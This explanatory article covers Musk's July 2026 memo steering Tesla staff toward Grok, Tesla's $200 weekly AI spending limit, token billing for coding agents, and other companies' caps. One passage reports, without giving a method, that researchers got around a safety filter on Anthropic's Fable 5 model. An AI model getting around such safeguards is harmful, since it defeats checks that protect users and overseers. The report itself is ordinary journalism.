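# Elon Musk's July 2026 memo telling Tesla staff to use Grok instead of Claude

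## The companies, the models and how AI coding tools are billed

On July 10, 2026, Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla, sent staff a memo telling them to switch "when possible" to Grok, an AI model made by another company he runs. He said they should switch because the newest version, Grok 4.5, cost less to use than its competitors. Four days earlier, Tesla had begun limiting each employee's AI spending to $200 a week. Its engineers reportedly preferred Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

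The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology industry, first reported both the memo and the limit. Electrek's *Musk tells Tesla staff to switch to Grok* (2026) reported the memo's main points to a wider readership. Musk's posts on X are public, so anyone can check them. The reporters cite unnamed sources for what Tesla's engineers thought of the tools.

### The companies

Tesla's shares trade publicly, so its AI bill comes out of its own shareholders' money. Grok comes from xAI, an AI developer that SpaceX, the rocket company Musk also leads, acquired in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX has since renamed it SpaceXAI. SpaceX listed its own shares in June. By July, then, Musk was running two listed companies with different sets of shareholders, and was asking the staff of one to use a product of the other. (Tesla also has financial ties to xAI, which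 complicates the question of who gains.)

A third company, Cursor, helped make Grok 4.5. Its product, also called Cursor, helps programmers write and correct code. The San Francisco startup Anysphere launched it in 2023. Programmers can use it with models from several developers, including Anthropic and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, both of which sell competing coding tools.

On the day of the memo, Cursor was still a separate company that SpaceX had agreed to buy. In April the two companies had agreed on a $10 billion collaboration that gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year. In June SpaceX announced that it would go ahead with the purchase, and according to WTOP (2026) its regulatory filing put the closing in the third quarter. Reports from the week of the memo disagree on whether SpaceX already owned Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on July 8, treated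 the purchase as done, while Martin Peers of The Information, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, correctly called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary". The deal took effect on August 14, according to a later filing cited in Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), and Cursor then announced that the process begun in April was complete.

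The price makes more sense given what xAI lacked. It had a model and a lot of computing power, but few business customers and no widely used program that let a model do a programmer's work. Semafor argued that Musk had realized this late, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all built such programs. Cursor brought xAI a program already used by many professional software engineers.

Anthropic makes Claude and sells it both through its own coding tool, Claude Code, and as a service that other companies build into their products. It competes with xAI for customers. It also rents computing capacity from Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, under one of several multibillion-dollar deals that SpaceX has made with AI companies.

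### The models in use in July 2026

The products at issue are all large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, including computer code, and produce new text in response to a user's input. Each developer sells several models at once that differ in ability and price, and replaces them every few months. Four of these models are relevant here.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28. Opus had long been the name of Anthropic's top line, and Musk was referring to it when he called Grok 4.5 "Opus-class". By then, however, Anthropic had introduced a higher tier with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a small group of vetted organizations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has added safeguards and is available to everyone else.

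Those safeguards affect ordinary programmers. When an automated filter judges a request to be risky, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the filter. Anthropic suspended access for all users, then restored it on July 1 with a stricter filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An engineer who chose Fable 5 in early July would therefore sometimes have been working with Opus 4.8.

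xAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5 on July 8, two days before the memo. In Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* the company describes a "mixture-of-experts" model, meaning one that uses only part of its network for each piece of text and so needs less computation than its full size would suggest. The training material included trillions of tokens of Cursor's own data, which record how programmers work with code and with AI tools. The developers then gave the model difficult problems in simulated working environments and reinforced the attempts that succeeded. Grok 4.5 became the default model in Grok Build, xAI's own coding tool, as well as an option in Cursor.

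The fourth model is Composer 2.5, which Cursor had made earlier and kept on sale. It specializes in coding, whereas Grok 4.5 is also meant for legal and financial work. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Cursor built Composer 2.5 by further training Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download.

The release dates affect how to interpret the reported opinions of Tesla's engineers. On July 10, the finished Grok 4.5 had been on sale for two days, and Fable 5 had been available for less than two weeks in total, including the days before its suspension. Tesla had been testing beta versions of Grok for months, so some staff may have seen Grok 4.5 early, but any habits the engineers had by July had probably formed mostly on older models from both companies.

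### How a coding agent works

A few years ago, programmers typically pasted a question into a chatbot and copied out the answer. Most of the spending at issue in 2026 is on coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Grok Build, which let a model read files, edit code and run tests over many steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the job into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that the three overlap.

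Take a small invented bug. An app shows how long a car has been charging, and the figure turns negative whenever the charge runs past midnight. An engineer types a sentence describing the problem and asks for a fix. The work might then go like this:

1. The agent program sends the model the engineer's sentence, along with standing instructions and a list of the actions available, such as searching files or running a command.
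2. The model's reply is a request to search the project for "charging time". The program runs the search and sends back the results.
3. The model's next reply is a request to open two of the files found. The program sends back their full contents.
4. The code turns out to subtract the starting hour from the finishing hour without regard to the date. The model writes a corrected version, and the program saves it.
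5. The program runs the project's tests. One fails, because another part of the app relied on the old format. The error message goes back to the model, which produces a second correction.
6. The tests pass, and the model writes the engineer a short summary.

The engineer has typed one sentence, and the program has called the model half a dozen times. A harder bug could take dozens or hundreds of calls.

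### Why the bill grows

Suppliers bill for the use of their models in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. In English, a token is often a short word or part of a longer one. The list price is the published price per million tokens, with a higher rate for output (what the model writes) than for input (what it reads). Output includes the working-out that many models write before they answer, and users can often choose how much of it they want. Opus 4.8, for instance, has an "effort" control. Its lower settings give quicker replies and use fewer tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026).

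Agents run up surprisingly large input totals because a language model keeps no memory from one call to the next. The agent program has to send the whole conversation again each time, with the latest result added at the end. The developer blog codewithmukesh describes Claude Code as a loop that runs a tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model.

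Some made-up numbers show the effect. Say the first call contains 10,000 tokens and every later call adds 2,000. After 20 calls the conversation is 48,000 tokens long. But the model has read 10,000 tokens on the first call, 12,000 on the second and so on up to 48,000 on the last, and those add up to 580,000. In general, if the first call has *a* tokens, each later call adds *b*, and there are *n* calls, the total input is

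*na* + *bn*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. With 40 calls the total is 1.96 million tokens, more than three times the total for 20 calls. Suppliers commonly charge less for text that the model has just processed, which considerably reduces the extra cost but does not eliminate it.

A bill can reach thousands of dollars without much more use. At an assumed $5 per million input tokens, which is within the range that suppliers charged in July 2026, a 40-call job costs about $9.80 in input. An engineer can also run several agents at once, and a feature Anthropic released with Opus 4.8 lets Claude run multiple "subagents" in parallel. Four agents that each finish ten such jobs a day would complete 200 in a five-day week, at an input cost of about $1,960. The reduced rate for repeated text would lower that figure, while output tokens, bigger files and longer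 jobs would raise it.

Two people familiar with the usage told The Information that software engineers at Tesla were often consuming thousands of dollars' worth of tokens each week. The figure is not an average and is not broken down by model or type of work. Some of this usage may not have been strictly necessary. Electrek reported that, to encourage adoption, certain teams had built internal dashboards ranking employees by token use, which gave engineers on those teams a reason to use more.

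Many tools charge for a subscription rather than for every token. The subscription includes a usage allowance, and the customer pays extra only above it. Cursor's plans include some Grok 4.5 use. Anthropic included Fable 5 in the allowance on several of its plans until July 7, after which those subscribers needed usage credits for it. Tesla's limit is in dollars, and the reports describe its engineers' token use in dollars, which suggests that the company was paying by use for much of their work. Large customers can also negotiate discounts, so list prices may overstate what Tesla paid.

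### Cost per task and benchmarks

Models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job, so the model with the lower list price is not always cheaper to use. A more useful figure is the cost per task, which is the average cost of having a model attempt one task, or the tokens used multiplied by the price per token. For example, if a model priced at $2 per million tokens needs three million tokens to fix a bug, the task costs $6. If a model priced at $5 per million needs only one million, the same task costs $5.

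Both companies have used this argument. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Dianne Penn defended its price by telling Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that customers would get a "lower overall cost per task". Musk advertised Grok 4.5 as cheaper and "more token-efficient" than Opus. Testing either claim means running the models on the same work and comparing the total cost. The word "attempt" in the definition matters because failed attempts use tokens too. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per completed task, not including the time engineers spend identifying the failures.

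Comparisons of this kind usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score models. Coding benchmarks are often built from real bug reports in public software projects. The agent starts with the code as it was before the bug was fixed, and its score is the share of tasks on which its code passes the tests.

A benchmark score depends on the model, the agent program around it, the effort setting and who ran the test. A higher effort setting gives the model a larger budget of tokens, which often lets it solve more problems at a higher cost. In its launch comparison for Grok 4.5, Cursor used scores that other developers had reported for their own models on two of the benchmarks, so the figures did not all come from one tester under the same conditions. Tesla's engineers write software for cars, robots and factories, much of it in private code that no public benchmark contains,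 so a model's success rate and cost per task there could be higher or lower than its published results.

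## What the memo said and how Musk described it a day later

Before Grok 4.5 went on sale, Tesla had already decided to limit its AI spending, and some of its staff were testing the model. Some accounts nonetheless treat the limit, the release and the memo as a single move.

- In June, Tesla told staff in an internal memo that the weekly limit would start on July 6, according to The Information.
- On Sunday, June 28, Musk announced on X that Grok 4.5 was in private beta at SpaceX and Tesla, meaning that only selected testers could use it. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* quotes the post, in which he described its early results as "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus".
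- On Monday, July 6, the limit took effect.
- On Wednesday, July 8, xAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5 to the public. xAI presented it as better than some OpenAI and Anthropic models but not their largest and latest ones, Axios reported.
- On Friday, July 10, Musk sent Tesla's staff the memo about Grok.
- On Saturday, July 11, he wrote on X that he had only asked Tesla and SpaceX to try the model.

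Tesla was therefore already trying to cut its AI bill when Grok 4.5 came out, and the memo came two days after customers could first see the model's prices. The timing is consistent with Musk's stated reason, cost, but equally consistent with him wanting more users for Grok 4.5 in its launch week.

### What is known of the memo's text

Only a few lines about the memo's contents are public. According to Electrek, which credits The Information, Musk told staff in the memo to switch to Grok "when possible", said Grok 4.5 has lower token costs than its competitors, and asked engineers to email him directly with feedback on the model.

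The reporters put only "when possible" in quotation marks, and "switch" is their paraphrase. Musk may well have used the word, but a reporter could also write "switch when possible" to summarize either a request to "move what you can to Grok" or a request to "give Grok a go when possible," which would mean different things for an engineer.

Later articles about the memo add little evidence because they mostly retell The Information's report, directly or through Electrek. Two French articles, *Elon Musk a demandé à ses employés de passer à Grok* on the programmers' site Developpez.com and Lautier's *Musk pousse les ingénieurs Tesla vers son IA Grok*, also change "when possible" to "dès que possible" ("as soon as possible"). "When possible" leaves room for tasks where Grok isn't good enough, whereas "as soon as possible" is about speed and suggests that everyone will switch eventually.

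Sina's *马斯克承认对手更强！但仍要求员工使用自家AI* (2026) says that staff are to move to Grok "where possible", but its headline, roughly "Musk admits rivals are stronger, but still requires staff to use his own AI", omits that condition. Sina published the article late on the morning of July 11 in China, when it was still Friday evening in the United States, so the unconditional version was circulating within hours of the memo.

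None of the reported wording mentions Claude. According to Electrek, the memo's comparison is with "competitors" in general, which would include OpenAI and Google. Separate reporting said that many of Tesla's engineers preferred Claude. "Use Grok instead of Claude" fairly describes what the memo would have meant for those engineers, but it is an inference from two reports, and Musk is not known to have written it.

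Headlines about what Musk "admits" overstate his concession. He said on X that Claude Fable 5 is better than Grok 4.5, but he was still promoting Grok as a match for Opus. Lautier's headline, in which Musk admits that Grok is "less good than Claude", wrongly extends his remark about one model to all of Anthropic's models.

"When possible" may also have had a more literal meaning for some staff. Tesla has a large factory near Berlin, and Axios reported that Grok 4.5 was not yet available in the European Union at launch. It is unclear whether staff at the factory could already use the model through Tesla's own systems.

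### The July 11 post

Basenor's *Grok 4.5 Explained* (2026) prints the text of Musk's post. Basenor sells accessories for Tesla cars, and its blog is enthusiastic about Musk's products, so its commentary deserves some caution. The quotation is probably accurate, though, because the blog shows a picture of the post. *Elon Musk le cere angajaților Tesla să treacă la Grok* (2026), from the Romanian technology site Playtech.ro, also paraphrases the same message.

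Musk wrote that he had only asked the two companies to try the model and find out whether it "solves their task", and had not told them to use it "no matter what". He added that they "should continue to use other AI models if those models outperform Grok."

The post partly confirms The Information's report. Musk acknowledged having asked Tesla to use the model in some way, so evidence of a request no longer rests only on one outlet's access to an internal document. He did not call the memo false or dispute the phrase "when possible". He also said he had asked SpaceX, which coverage of the memo had left out. That weakens the idea that he singled out Tesla, but SpaceX owns xAI and Tesla does not, so the same request means something different at each company.

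Musk denied giving an instruction to use Grok "no matter what". Basenor presents this as a rebuttal of reports that the companies had to adopt Grok exclusively. But Electrek printed a phrase, reportedly from the memo, that already allowed for exceptions. In its opinion section, Electrek went further and accused Musk of "mandating" the choice and "forcing everyone onto Grok". His denial is a better response to that commentary than to the news report.

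The post also doesn't mention price, although the memo's main argument for switching was reportedly that Grok cost less. Instead, the post bases the choice on whether Grok "solves their task" and whether another model outperforms it.

Musk's post is the closest thing to a company response. Electrek's article on the memo includes no comment from Tesla, xAI or Anthropic. Musk posted publicly on X, and it is not known whether he sent Tesla's staff the same clarification. If he did not, the post may have changed little inside Tesla, because engineers choosing a model would have had a memo from the chief executive and, at most, a social media post clarifying it.

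No further memo to Tesla staff about Grok appears to have become public by early December 2026. The reported reason in the July memo concerned one version of Grok. Musk had said in June that xAI meant to release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year, so the cost comparison would have needed redoing within weeks. His next staff message to attract much attention was to employees of a different company, Cursor. Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* describes a mid-August meeting where, according to five unnamed people cited by The Information, Musk told them he had bought Cursor to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

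### Whether the two statements conflict

They conflict for some tasks and not for others. The table applies each statement, read literally, to an engineer who has been using Claude.

| How Grok does on the task | The memo as reported | The July 11 post |
|---|---|---|
| As well as Claude | Use Grok | Try Grok, with no reason given to go back |
| Adequately, but Claude does better | Use Grok, because it is possible | Keep using Claude |
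| It fails | Use another model | Use another model |

The memo and the post differ only in the middle row. Suppose Grok can fix a bug after three attempts and some help from the engineer, while Claude fixes it on the first attempt. Under the memo, the engineer would use Grok because doing so is clearly possible, but under the post they would use Claude because it clearly outperformed Grok.

Musk's other remarks from the same days do not make clear which he meant. He conceded that Fable 5 was better but added that most tasks did not need a model that capable. That is an argument for using whatever is good enough, which is closer to the memo's position. "Outperform" is also ambiguous. If it refers only to the quality of the result, engineers who preferred Claude were allowed to keep using it. If it also includes cost, Grok could outperform Claude even on a job that Claude did better, and the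 post would hardly change the memo.

### Order, default or trial

Electrek treated the memo as an order. The word "switch", if Musk used it, is an imperative, and he could fire the people who received it. The request for feedback could also add to the pressure, because an engineer who wanted to report that Claude was better would have to tell Musk personally. Electrek also argued that Musk resorted to a mandate because staff who were free to choose kept choosing Claude, but this is a guess about his motive that the memo's reported wording does not support.

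The reports also mention no deadline, no penalty and no removal of other companies' models, and without such measures an order is usually hard to enforce. The Decoder's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200 per week* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the suppliers on Bottle Rocket, Tesla's internal platform for approved AI models. No report on the memo suggests that this changed on July 10.

Musk described the memo as a request to try the model, and he had made similar requests before. Electrek's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200/week except for Grok* reports that he emailed everyone at Tesla to encourage them to try Composer, Cursor's coding model, after xAI began working with Cursor in April. In a December 2025 post, reported in LatestLY's *‘Claude Opus 4.5 Is Outstanding’* (2025), he praised Anthropic's model at the time and said that Tesla's chip designers preferred Grok even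 though he had asked them to test Opus. This shows that he sometimes asks for a trial and lets a team keep its preference, but it is a weak precedent for July because the team preferred his own product. Asking engineers for feedback also makes sense if the purpose was a trial.

But the rest of the memo doesn't fit well with a trial. Tesla's engineers had been testing unreleased versions of Grok for months, and xAI's product lead, Andrew Milich, was collecting their reactions in Tesla's internal chat channels. Basenor reports Musk saying around the launch that engineers at Tesla and SpaceX found Grok 4.5 "genuinely useful". So by July 10 he was describing the test as a success, although many employees outside the test group may not have used the model yet. The stated reason, a lower price, also fits poorly with a trial, because it is a reason to adopt a tool that works, and a trial is meant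 to find out whether it does. Reports of the April email say Musk encouraged staff to "try" Composer, while reports of the July memo say he told them to "switch". If those were his own words, he had become firmer.

The simplest reading is that staff should use Grok by default and something else when Grok can't do the job well enough. This explains "switch", "when possible" and the argument from cost, and it matches Musk's remark that most tasks do not need the best model. Playtech.ro similarly argued that Tesla could encourage Grok for routine jobs without banning competing models from difficult projects. It also warned that pushing a default too hard is risky at a company whose code runs cars and factories, because one mistake that reaches production can cost far more than the tokens saved.

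On this reading, Musk did give an instruction on July 10, and "I just asked" understates it. In his July 11 post, he then widened the exceptions from tasks Grok could not do to tasks another model did better. The full text of the memo could change this judgment. Musk's account would look much stronger if the sentence containing "when possible" began with "please try", and Electrek's would look much stronger if the memo set a date for moving.

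The memo's exact wording may have made little difference to the heaviest users. An engineer who had been using thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week would have needed approval to spend more than $200 even without the memo.

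## How Tesla's $200 weekly limit worked, and how it compares with other companies' limits

Tesla could enforce a spending limit in July 2026 largely because it had already moved most of its staff's AI use onto one system. Before that, some employees used AI at work through personal accounts, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla to Impose $200 Weekly Limit on AI Usage, Exempts Beta Versions*. A company can't limit spending it doesn't see, and it has little control over what confidential material employees send through private accounts.

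### From personal accounts to a spending limit

Tesla launched Bottle Rocket in 2025 as a single platform where staff could use approved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Cursor. Outlook Business says the platform also offered unreleased versions. These were probably versions of Grok and Cursor's Composer, the only models Electrek mentions as being tested early at Tesla.

For a while, Bottle Rocket was one of several options. Over the first half of 2026, Tesla's leadership drew up a list of approved models and formal security policies for the whole company. Electrek reports that in the spring Tesla began restricting access to models outside Bottle Rocket on its laptops and networks. It also held sessions warning staff not to put confidential data into unapproved systems.

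The block was reportedly meant to prevent leaks, but it also made the $200 weekly limit harder to get around. Without it, an engineer who reached the limit could have switched to a personal Claude account on the same laptop, at their own expense and outside Tesla's security rules.

During the same months, Tesla was pushing its staff to use more AI, partly through dashboards that ranked employees by token use. Outlook Business describes the dashboards as Tesla's own way of monitoring staff, and the opinion section of Electrek's article blames the whole company for them. The article's news section attributes them only to "some teams", which is more specific and probably more accurate.

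Many software engineers then ran up bills of thousands of dollars a week. The encouragement, which Electrek presents as the cause, can only be part of the explanation. Coding agents were using far more tokens than chatbots had, and suppliers were changing how they charged. In the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*, Carter Busse of the software company Workato says the company's spending rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic moved it to token-based pricing in May. Its staff had not changed how they worked overnight. It is not known whether Tesla's contracts changed similarly.

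The limit announced in Tesla's June memo took effect on July 6. Staff needed approval to spend more than $200 a week, and Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported that the approval had to come from a manager. The limit applied to staff in general, not just engineers.

Tesla has not said which tools and subscriptions count toward the $200 limit, and it had not replied to a request for comment when PYMNTS's *Tesla Pumps Brakes on In-House AI Usage* (2026) appeared on July 5. The public reports also leave out whether one approval lasts for a week or a whole project, and whether employees can carry unused money over to the next week.

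### What the exemption covered

The Information reported that "beta versions of xAI products" did not count toward the limit, citing two people familiar with the matter. It cited the memo itself for the sign-off requirement. Electrek attributes both the exemption and the sign-off requirement to the memo. The exemption may well have been in the memo, but the public evidence for it is the account of those two unnamed people.

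Other outlets described the exemption more broadly. Electrek's headline says "except for Grok", although its article keeps the word "beta". The Chinese technology site TMTPost took a short item, *特斯拉限制员工AI使用开销，美国多家科技企业收紧AI支出*, from the state broadcaster's finance channel on July 4. It says that Grok use does not count toward the $200 at all. None of these outlets cites a source of its own for the broader version. They appear to have shortened what The Information wrote, so the narrower wording is more reliable.

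Grok 4.5 was exempt under either wording when the limit took effect, because it was still in private beta. xAI released it two days later, on Wednesday. If Tesla applied the narrow wording literally, use of Grok 4.5 then began to count toward the $200, as use of Claude did, and it still counted when Musk sent his memo that Friday. If Tesla exempted Grok as a whole, staff could continue to use the model as much as they liked.

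There is no report of how Tesla handled the change. Musk argued in the memo that Grok 4.5 had lower token costs, which makes a little more sense if Grok counted toward the $200 limit. Engineers could then use a cheaper model more before reaching the limit, whereas the price of an exempt model wouldn't affect them. This is only weak evidence that Grok counted, because Musk could have been thinking of Tesla's total bill.

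Even on the narrow wording, the exemption extended beyond the beta of Grok 4.5. Musk had promised a new model every month, and any test version that reached Tesla would have been exempt until its release. An engineer could have had unlimited use by always working with an unfinished model, which is an odd thing for a company to encourage if the code is going into cars. "Products" could also include coding tools, so if xAI had labelled one of its tools a beta, Tesla might have exempted work done in it even with a finished model.

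Mint says the exemption encouraged heavy users to move to Composer as well as Grok. That is doubtful for July, because Composer 2.5 was already on sale rather than in beta, and it was not strictly an xAI product because Cursor did not yet belong to SpaceX.

There are ordinary reasons to exempt test versions from a dollar limit, since they often have no list price to count and employees who try them help the developer. Electrek assumes that Tesla was paying xAI for this use, but no public evidence shows that it was. Whether or not Tesla paid, the exemption favored xAI, another Musk company, over its competitors.

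### How the limit changes an engineer's choices

Tesla's engineers don't pay for the models they use at work, so below $200 a week they have no reason not to pick the one they like best, however expensive it is. To spend more than that, an engineer has to ask, explain why the work needs it, perhaps wait, and risk a refusal.

The limit also affects heavy users' choices before they reach it, because someone who expects to run out by Thursday has a reason to spend less on Monday.

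Tesla's $200 weekly limit doesn't affect an employee who spends $60 a week on Claude. eWeek's *Apple Reportedly Cuts Engineers’ AI Spending Cap by 33%* makes the same point about a $200 daily limit at Apple, which saves the company nothing on an engineer who was already spending $150 a day.

An engineer who spends $2,000 a week on Claude is $1,800 over the limit. The table compares three users under the two readings of the exemption. For illustration, it assumes that Grok would do the same work at 40 percent of Claude's cost.

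| Weekly spending on Claude | If Grok is exempt | If Grok counts toward the $200 |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | No reason to change | No reason to change |
| $500 | Moving 60 percent of the work to Grok avoids asking | Moving all of it brings spending to exactly $200 |
| $2,000 | Moving 90 percent of the work avoids asking | Moving all of it still leaves a bill of $800, so the engineer has to ask |

The bottom row is where the wording of the exemption matters most. In general, if an engineer's work costs *W* dollars a week on Claude and Grok does it for a fraction *r* of that, switching completely gets the engineer under the limit only if

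*rW* ≤ 200

Grok would have to cost a tenth as much as Claude for the $2,000 user to stay within the limit. Otherwise, a heavy user needs approval for either model and may as well request the one they prefer, although a manager might find it easier to approve $600 of extra spending than $1,800. If Grok is exempt, the same person can avoid asking by moving most of their work to it. The wide version of the exemption would therefore have given the heaviest AI users a strong incentive to switch to Grok. Under the narrow version, once Grok 4.5 was out of beta, the difference in price was almost the only incentive left.

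The limit's effect also depends on how often managers approved requests. If they approved nearly all of them, the limit did little more than give Tesla a record of who was spending what and make engineers think twice before spending more. If they often refused, some engineers had to use less AI or a cheaper model. After July 10, it would have been natural for a manager to ask whether an engineer had tried Grok first, since Musk had just told everyone to. No reporter has described how managers handled these requests.

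Unless Tesla lets unused money carry over, a limit of $200 a week is stricter than one of $800 a month. Suppose an engineer spends $50 a week for three weeks and then $600 in the fourth, when a difficult bug turns up. The total is only $750, but the engineer would need approval in the fourth week under the weekly limit and wouldn't need it under the monthly one.

At $200 a week, an employee could spend up to $10,400 a year without approval. An engineer spending $2,000 a week would spend $104,000 a year, so Tesla would save $93,600 a year by bringing that engineer down to the limit. The total saving depends on how many such engineers there were, which the reports don't give, and on how much of their work moved to models that Tesla paid for in some other way.

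### Why ranking staff by tokens encourages waste

Token counts are a poor measure of what someone got done, because they measure how much computation the person bought. An employee who wants to climb a ranking can use more tokens without doing anything useful.

Agents make this worse, because the cost of a conversation grows faster than its length. In the earlier example, 40 calls in one unbroken conversation used 1.96 million input tokens. An engineer who starts a fresh conversation halfway through makes the same 40 calls with 1.16 million, which costs the company about 40 percent less but puts that engineer lower in the ranking.

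Some Meta employees inflated their token use, though nobody has reported that Tesla's staff did the same. Meta had a dashboard called Claudeonomics that ranked up to 250 employees, and some told agents to run several tasks at once just to use more tokens, according to The Information's *Tokenminimizing*. A copy of the dashboard showed 60.2 trillion tokens used in 30 days, which would cost about $30 million at an assumed average of 50 cents per million tokens. Usage rose to 73.7 trillion before the ranking came down.

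Amazon employees had a ranking called KiroRank, named after the company's coding tool, Kiro. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, some gave agents unnecessary tasks to move up the ranking. Amazon said that a group of employees had built it and that it was never an official tool. But Amazon also wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, and one employee told 404 Media, a technology news site, that they had cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

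Amazon withdrew support for the ranking and adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which is meant to track how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This is a better measure because deployed code has at least passed some kind of check, but it could still reward many small changes over one important one.

This history makes the large bills at Tesla harder to interpret. Tesla could cut any spending that came from people competing on a dashboard without losing anything, but if most of the spending was for real work, a $200 limit would cut some useful work too. The reports don't give enough detail to tell how much of the spending was for real work, and Tesla may not have known either.

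### Limits that only control cost

Uber, Meta, Amazon and Walmart took quite different measures, some of which didn't limit individual spending. News stories about Tesla usually mention the four companies in one sentence, as if they had all done the same thing.

Uber is the closest match. It had ranked its teams by AI use, and by April it had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools, Angelo (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. In *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) was not surprised by the overspending, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become.

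Uber responded with a limit of $1,500 a month, which became public on June 2. The limit applies separately to each tool and only to coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, an Uber spokesperson told Bloomberg (Lung, 2026, *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*). An engineer who has used up $1,500 in Claude Code can keep working in Cursor, which also offers Anthropic's models. Many later reports, including those of Electrek and Mint, wrongly give the $1,500 as a total for each employee. Employees can track their spending on a personal dashboard and ask permission to exceed the limit.

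Apple also limits spending in dollars, but by the day. Some of its engineers could spend $300 a day until October 2026 and $200 a day after that, according to *Apple Is Reportedly Slashing AI Budgets* (Shibu, 2026), an Entrepreneur article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Tesla's limit is low compared with the other two companies' limits when all three are converted to the same periods. The figures for Apple assume a five-day week and no holidays.

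| Limit without special approval | Per week | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, all counted AI spending | $200 | $10,400 |
| Uber, one coding tool | about $346 | $18,000 |
| Uber, two coding tools | about $692 | $36,000 |
| Apple, some engineers, from October | $1,000 | $52,000 |

Willison calculated that Uber's $36,000 limit is roughly 11 percent of the median pay of its American software engineers, about $330,000 a year. He thought the limit was a sensible response and wrote that his own heavy use would fit within it. He puts that use at about $1,000 a month with each of two suppliers. The total is more than double Tesla's limit, which comes to $867 a month.

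A low limit may not be strict in practice, since approval to exceed it may be easy to get. But the gap is large, and Tesla's heavy users had to cut back more than most to stay within the limit. The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over* reports that Microsoft found some engineers using $500 to $2,000 worth of Claude Code tokens a month. Tesla's heavy users were often using thousands of dollars' worth a week.

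Walmart's limit is closer to the opposite of Tesla's, because it applies to an AI agent that Walmart developed itself. Staff use the agent, Code Puppy, for spreadsheets and presentations as well as code. They used to have unlimited tokens and now get a fixed number, according to the Miami Herald's *Walmart caps usage of an AI tool for employees after high demand* (2026). The number is not public. Staff can still use Claude and ChatGPT, so the reported policy doesn't push them toward Walmart's own product. If anything, it gives those who run out of Code Puppy tokens a reason to use another company's tool.

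Neither Uber nor Apple is reported to favor its own products in its limits, although Apple has encouraged some teams to use cheaper models or ones that run on their devices.

### Companies that also steer staff to their own tools

Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all sell or build AI tools, and each has tried to get its engineers to use them instead of Claude Code.

In a memo on June 9, Meta told about 6,000 employees that it was on course to spend billions of dollars on staff use of AI in 2026. It was building a dashboard called AI Gateway to track this spending, with alerts for sudden increases, and planned to introduce budgets in 2027. Meta announced no figure per person, so in the summer of 2026 the limit was still only a plan. The memo also covered moving staff from outside tools to MetaCode, Meta's own coding assistant, though other companies' models would stay available. To reduce its dependence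 on Claude, Meta had assigned engineers to produce training problems for MetaCode. The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* notes that Meta's own models were not yet competitive with the best.

Amazon steered employees toward its own tool first, and their spending had little to do with it. In November 2025, Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* reported that the company had made Kiro its recommended tool and did not plan to support any more outside tools. Developers objected, and some who had to sell Claude Code to Amazon's cloud customers found it awkward that they couldn't use it themselves. About six months later, Amazon gave in and made Claude Code available, with OpenAI's Codex to follow, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* in Futurism. Amazon said that 83 percent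 of its engineers were using Kiro.

Amazon mostly relied on persuasion to control AI costs. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The Financial Times lists Amazon among companies that introduced caps, discouraged waste or promoted cheaper models, but reports no spending limit per employee there.

Microsoft went furthest. In December 2025 it had given thousands of employees access to Claude Code, and they preferred it to the company's own GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent run by typing commands. In May 2026 Microsoft was reportedly cancelling most of the Claude Code licenses in the division that makes Windows and Office, with use to end by late June. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*, which summarizes reporting by The Verge, the official reason was to settle on one tool that Microsoft could adapt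 to its own needs. Sources said the cancellations would also lower expenses as the financial year ended on June 30.

Tesla was not unusual in having a cost problem, a product it favored, and engineers who preferred Claude. On paper, its method was milder than Microsoft's, because Tesla left Claude on Bottle Rocket and asked for approval above a certain amount, while Microsoft took Claude Code away.

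Microsoft's developers could still use Claude through Copilot CLI, which offers Anthropic's models. Amazon's Kiro also relies heavily on Anthropic's technology. Microsoft and Amazon were therefore mainly choosing the program developers used to access the model, a choice that affects convenience and features. Tesla's exemption and Musk's memo favored a different model, which can change the quality of the code. Grok also did not belong to Tesla, whereas Kiro, MetaCode and Copilot belong to the companies that promoted them.

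### Changes by late 2026

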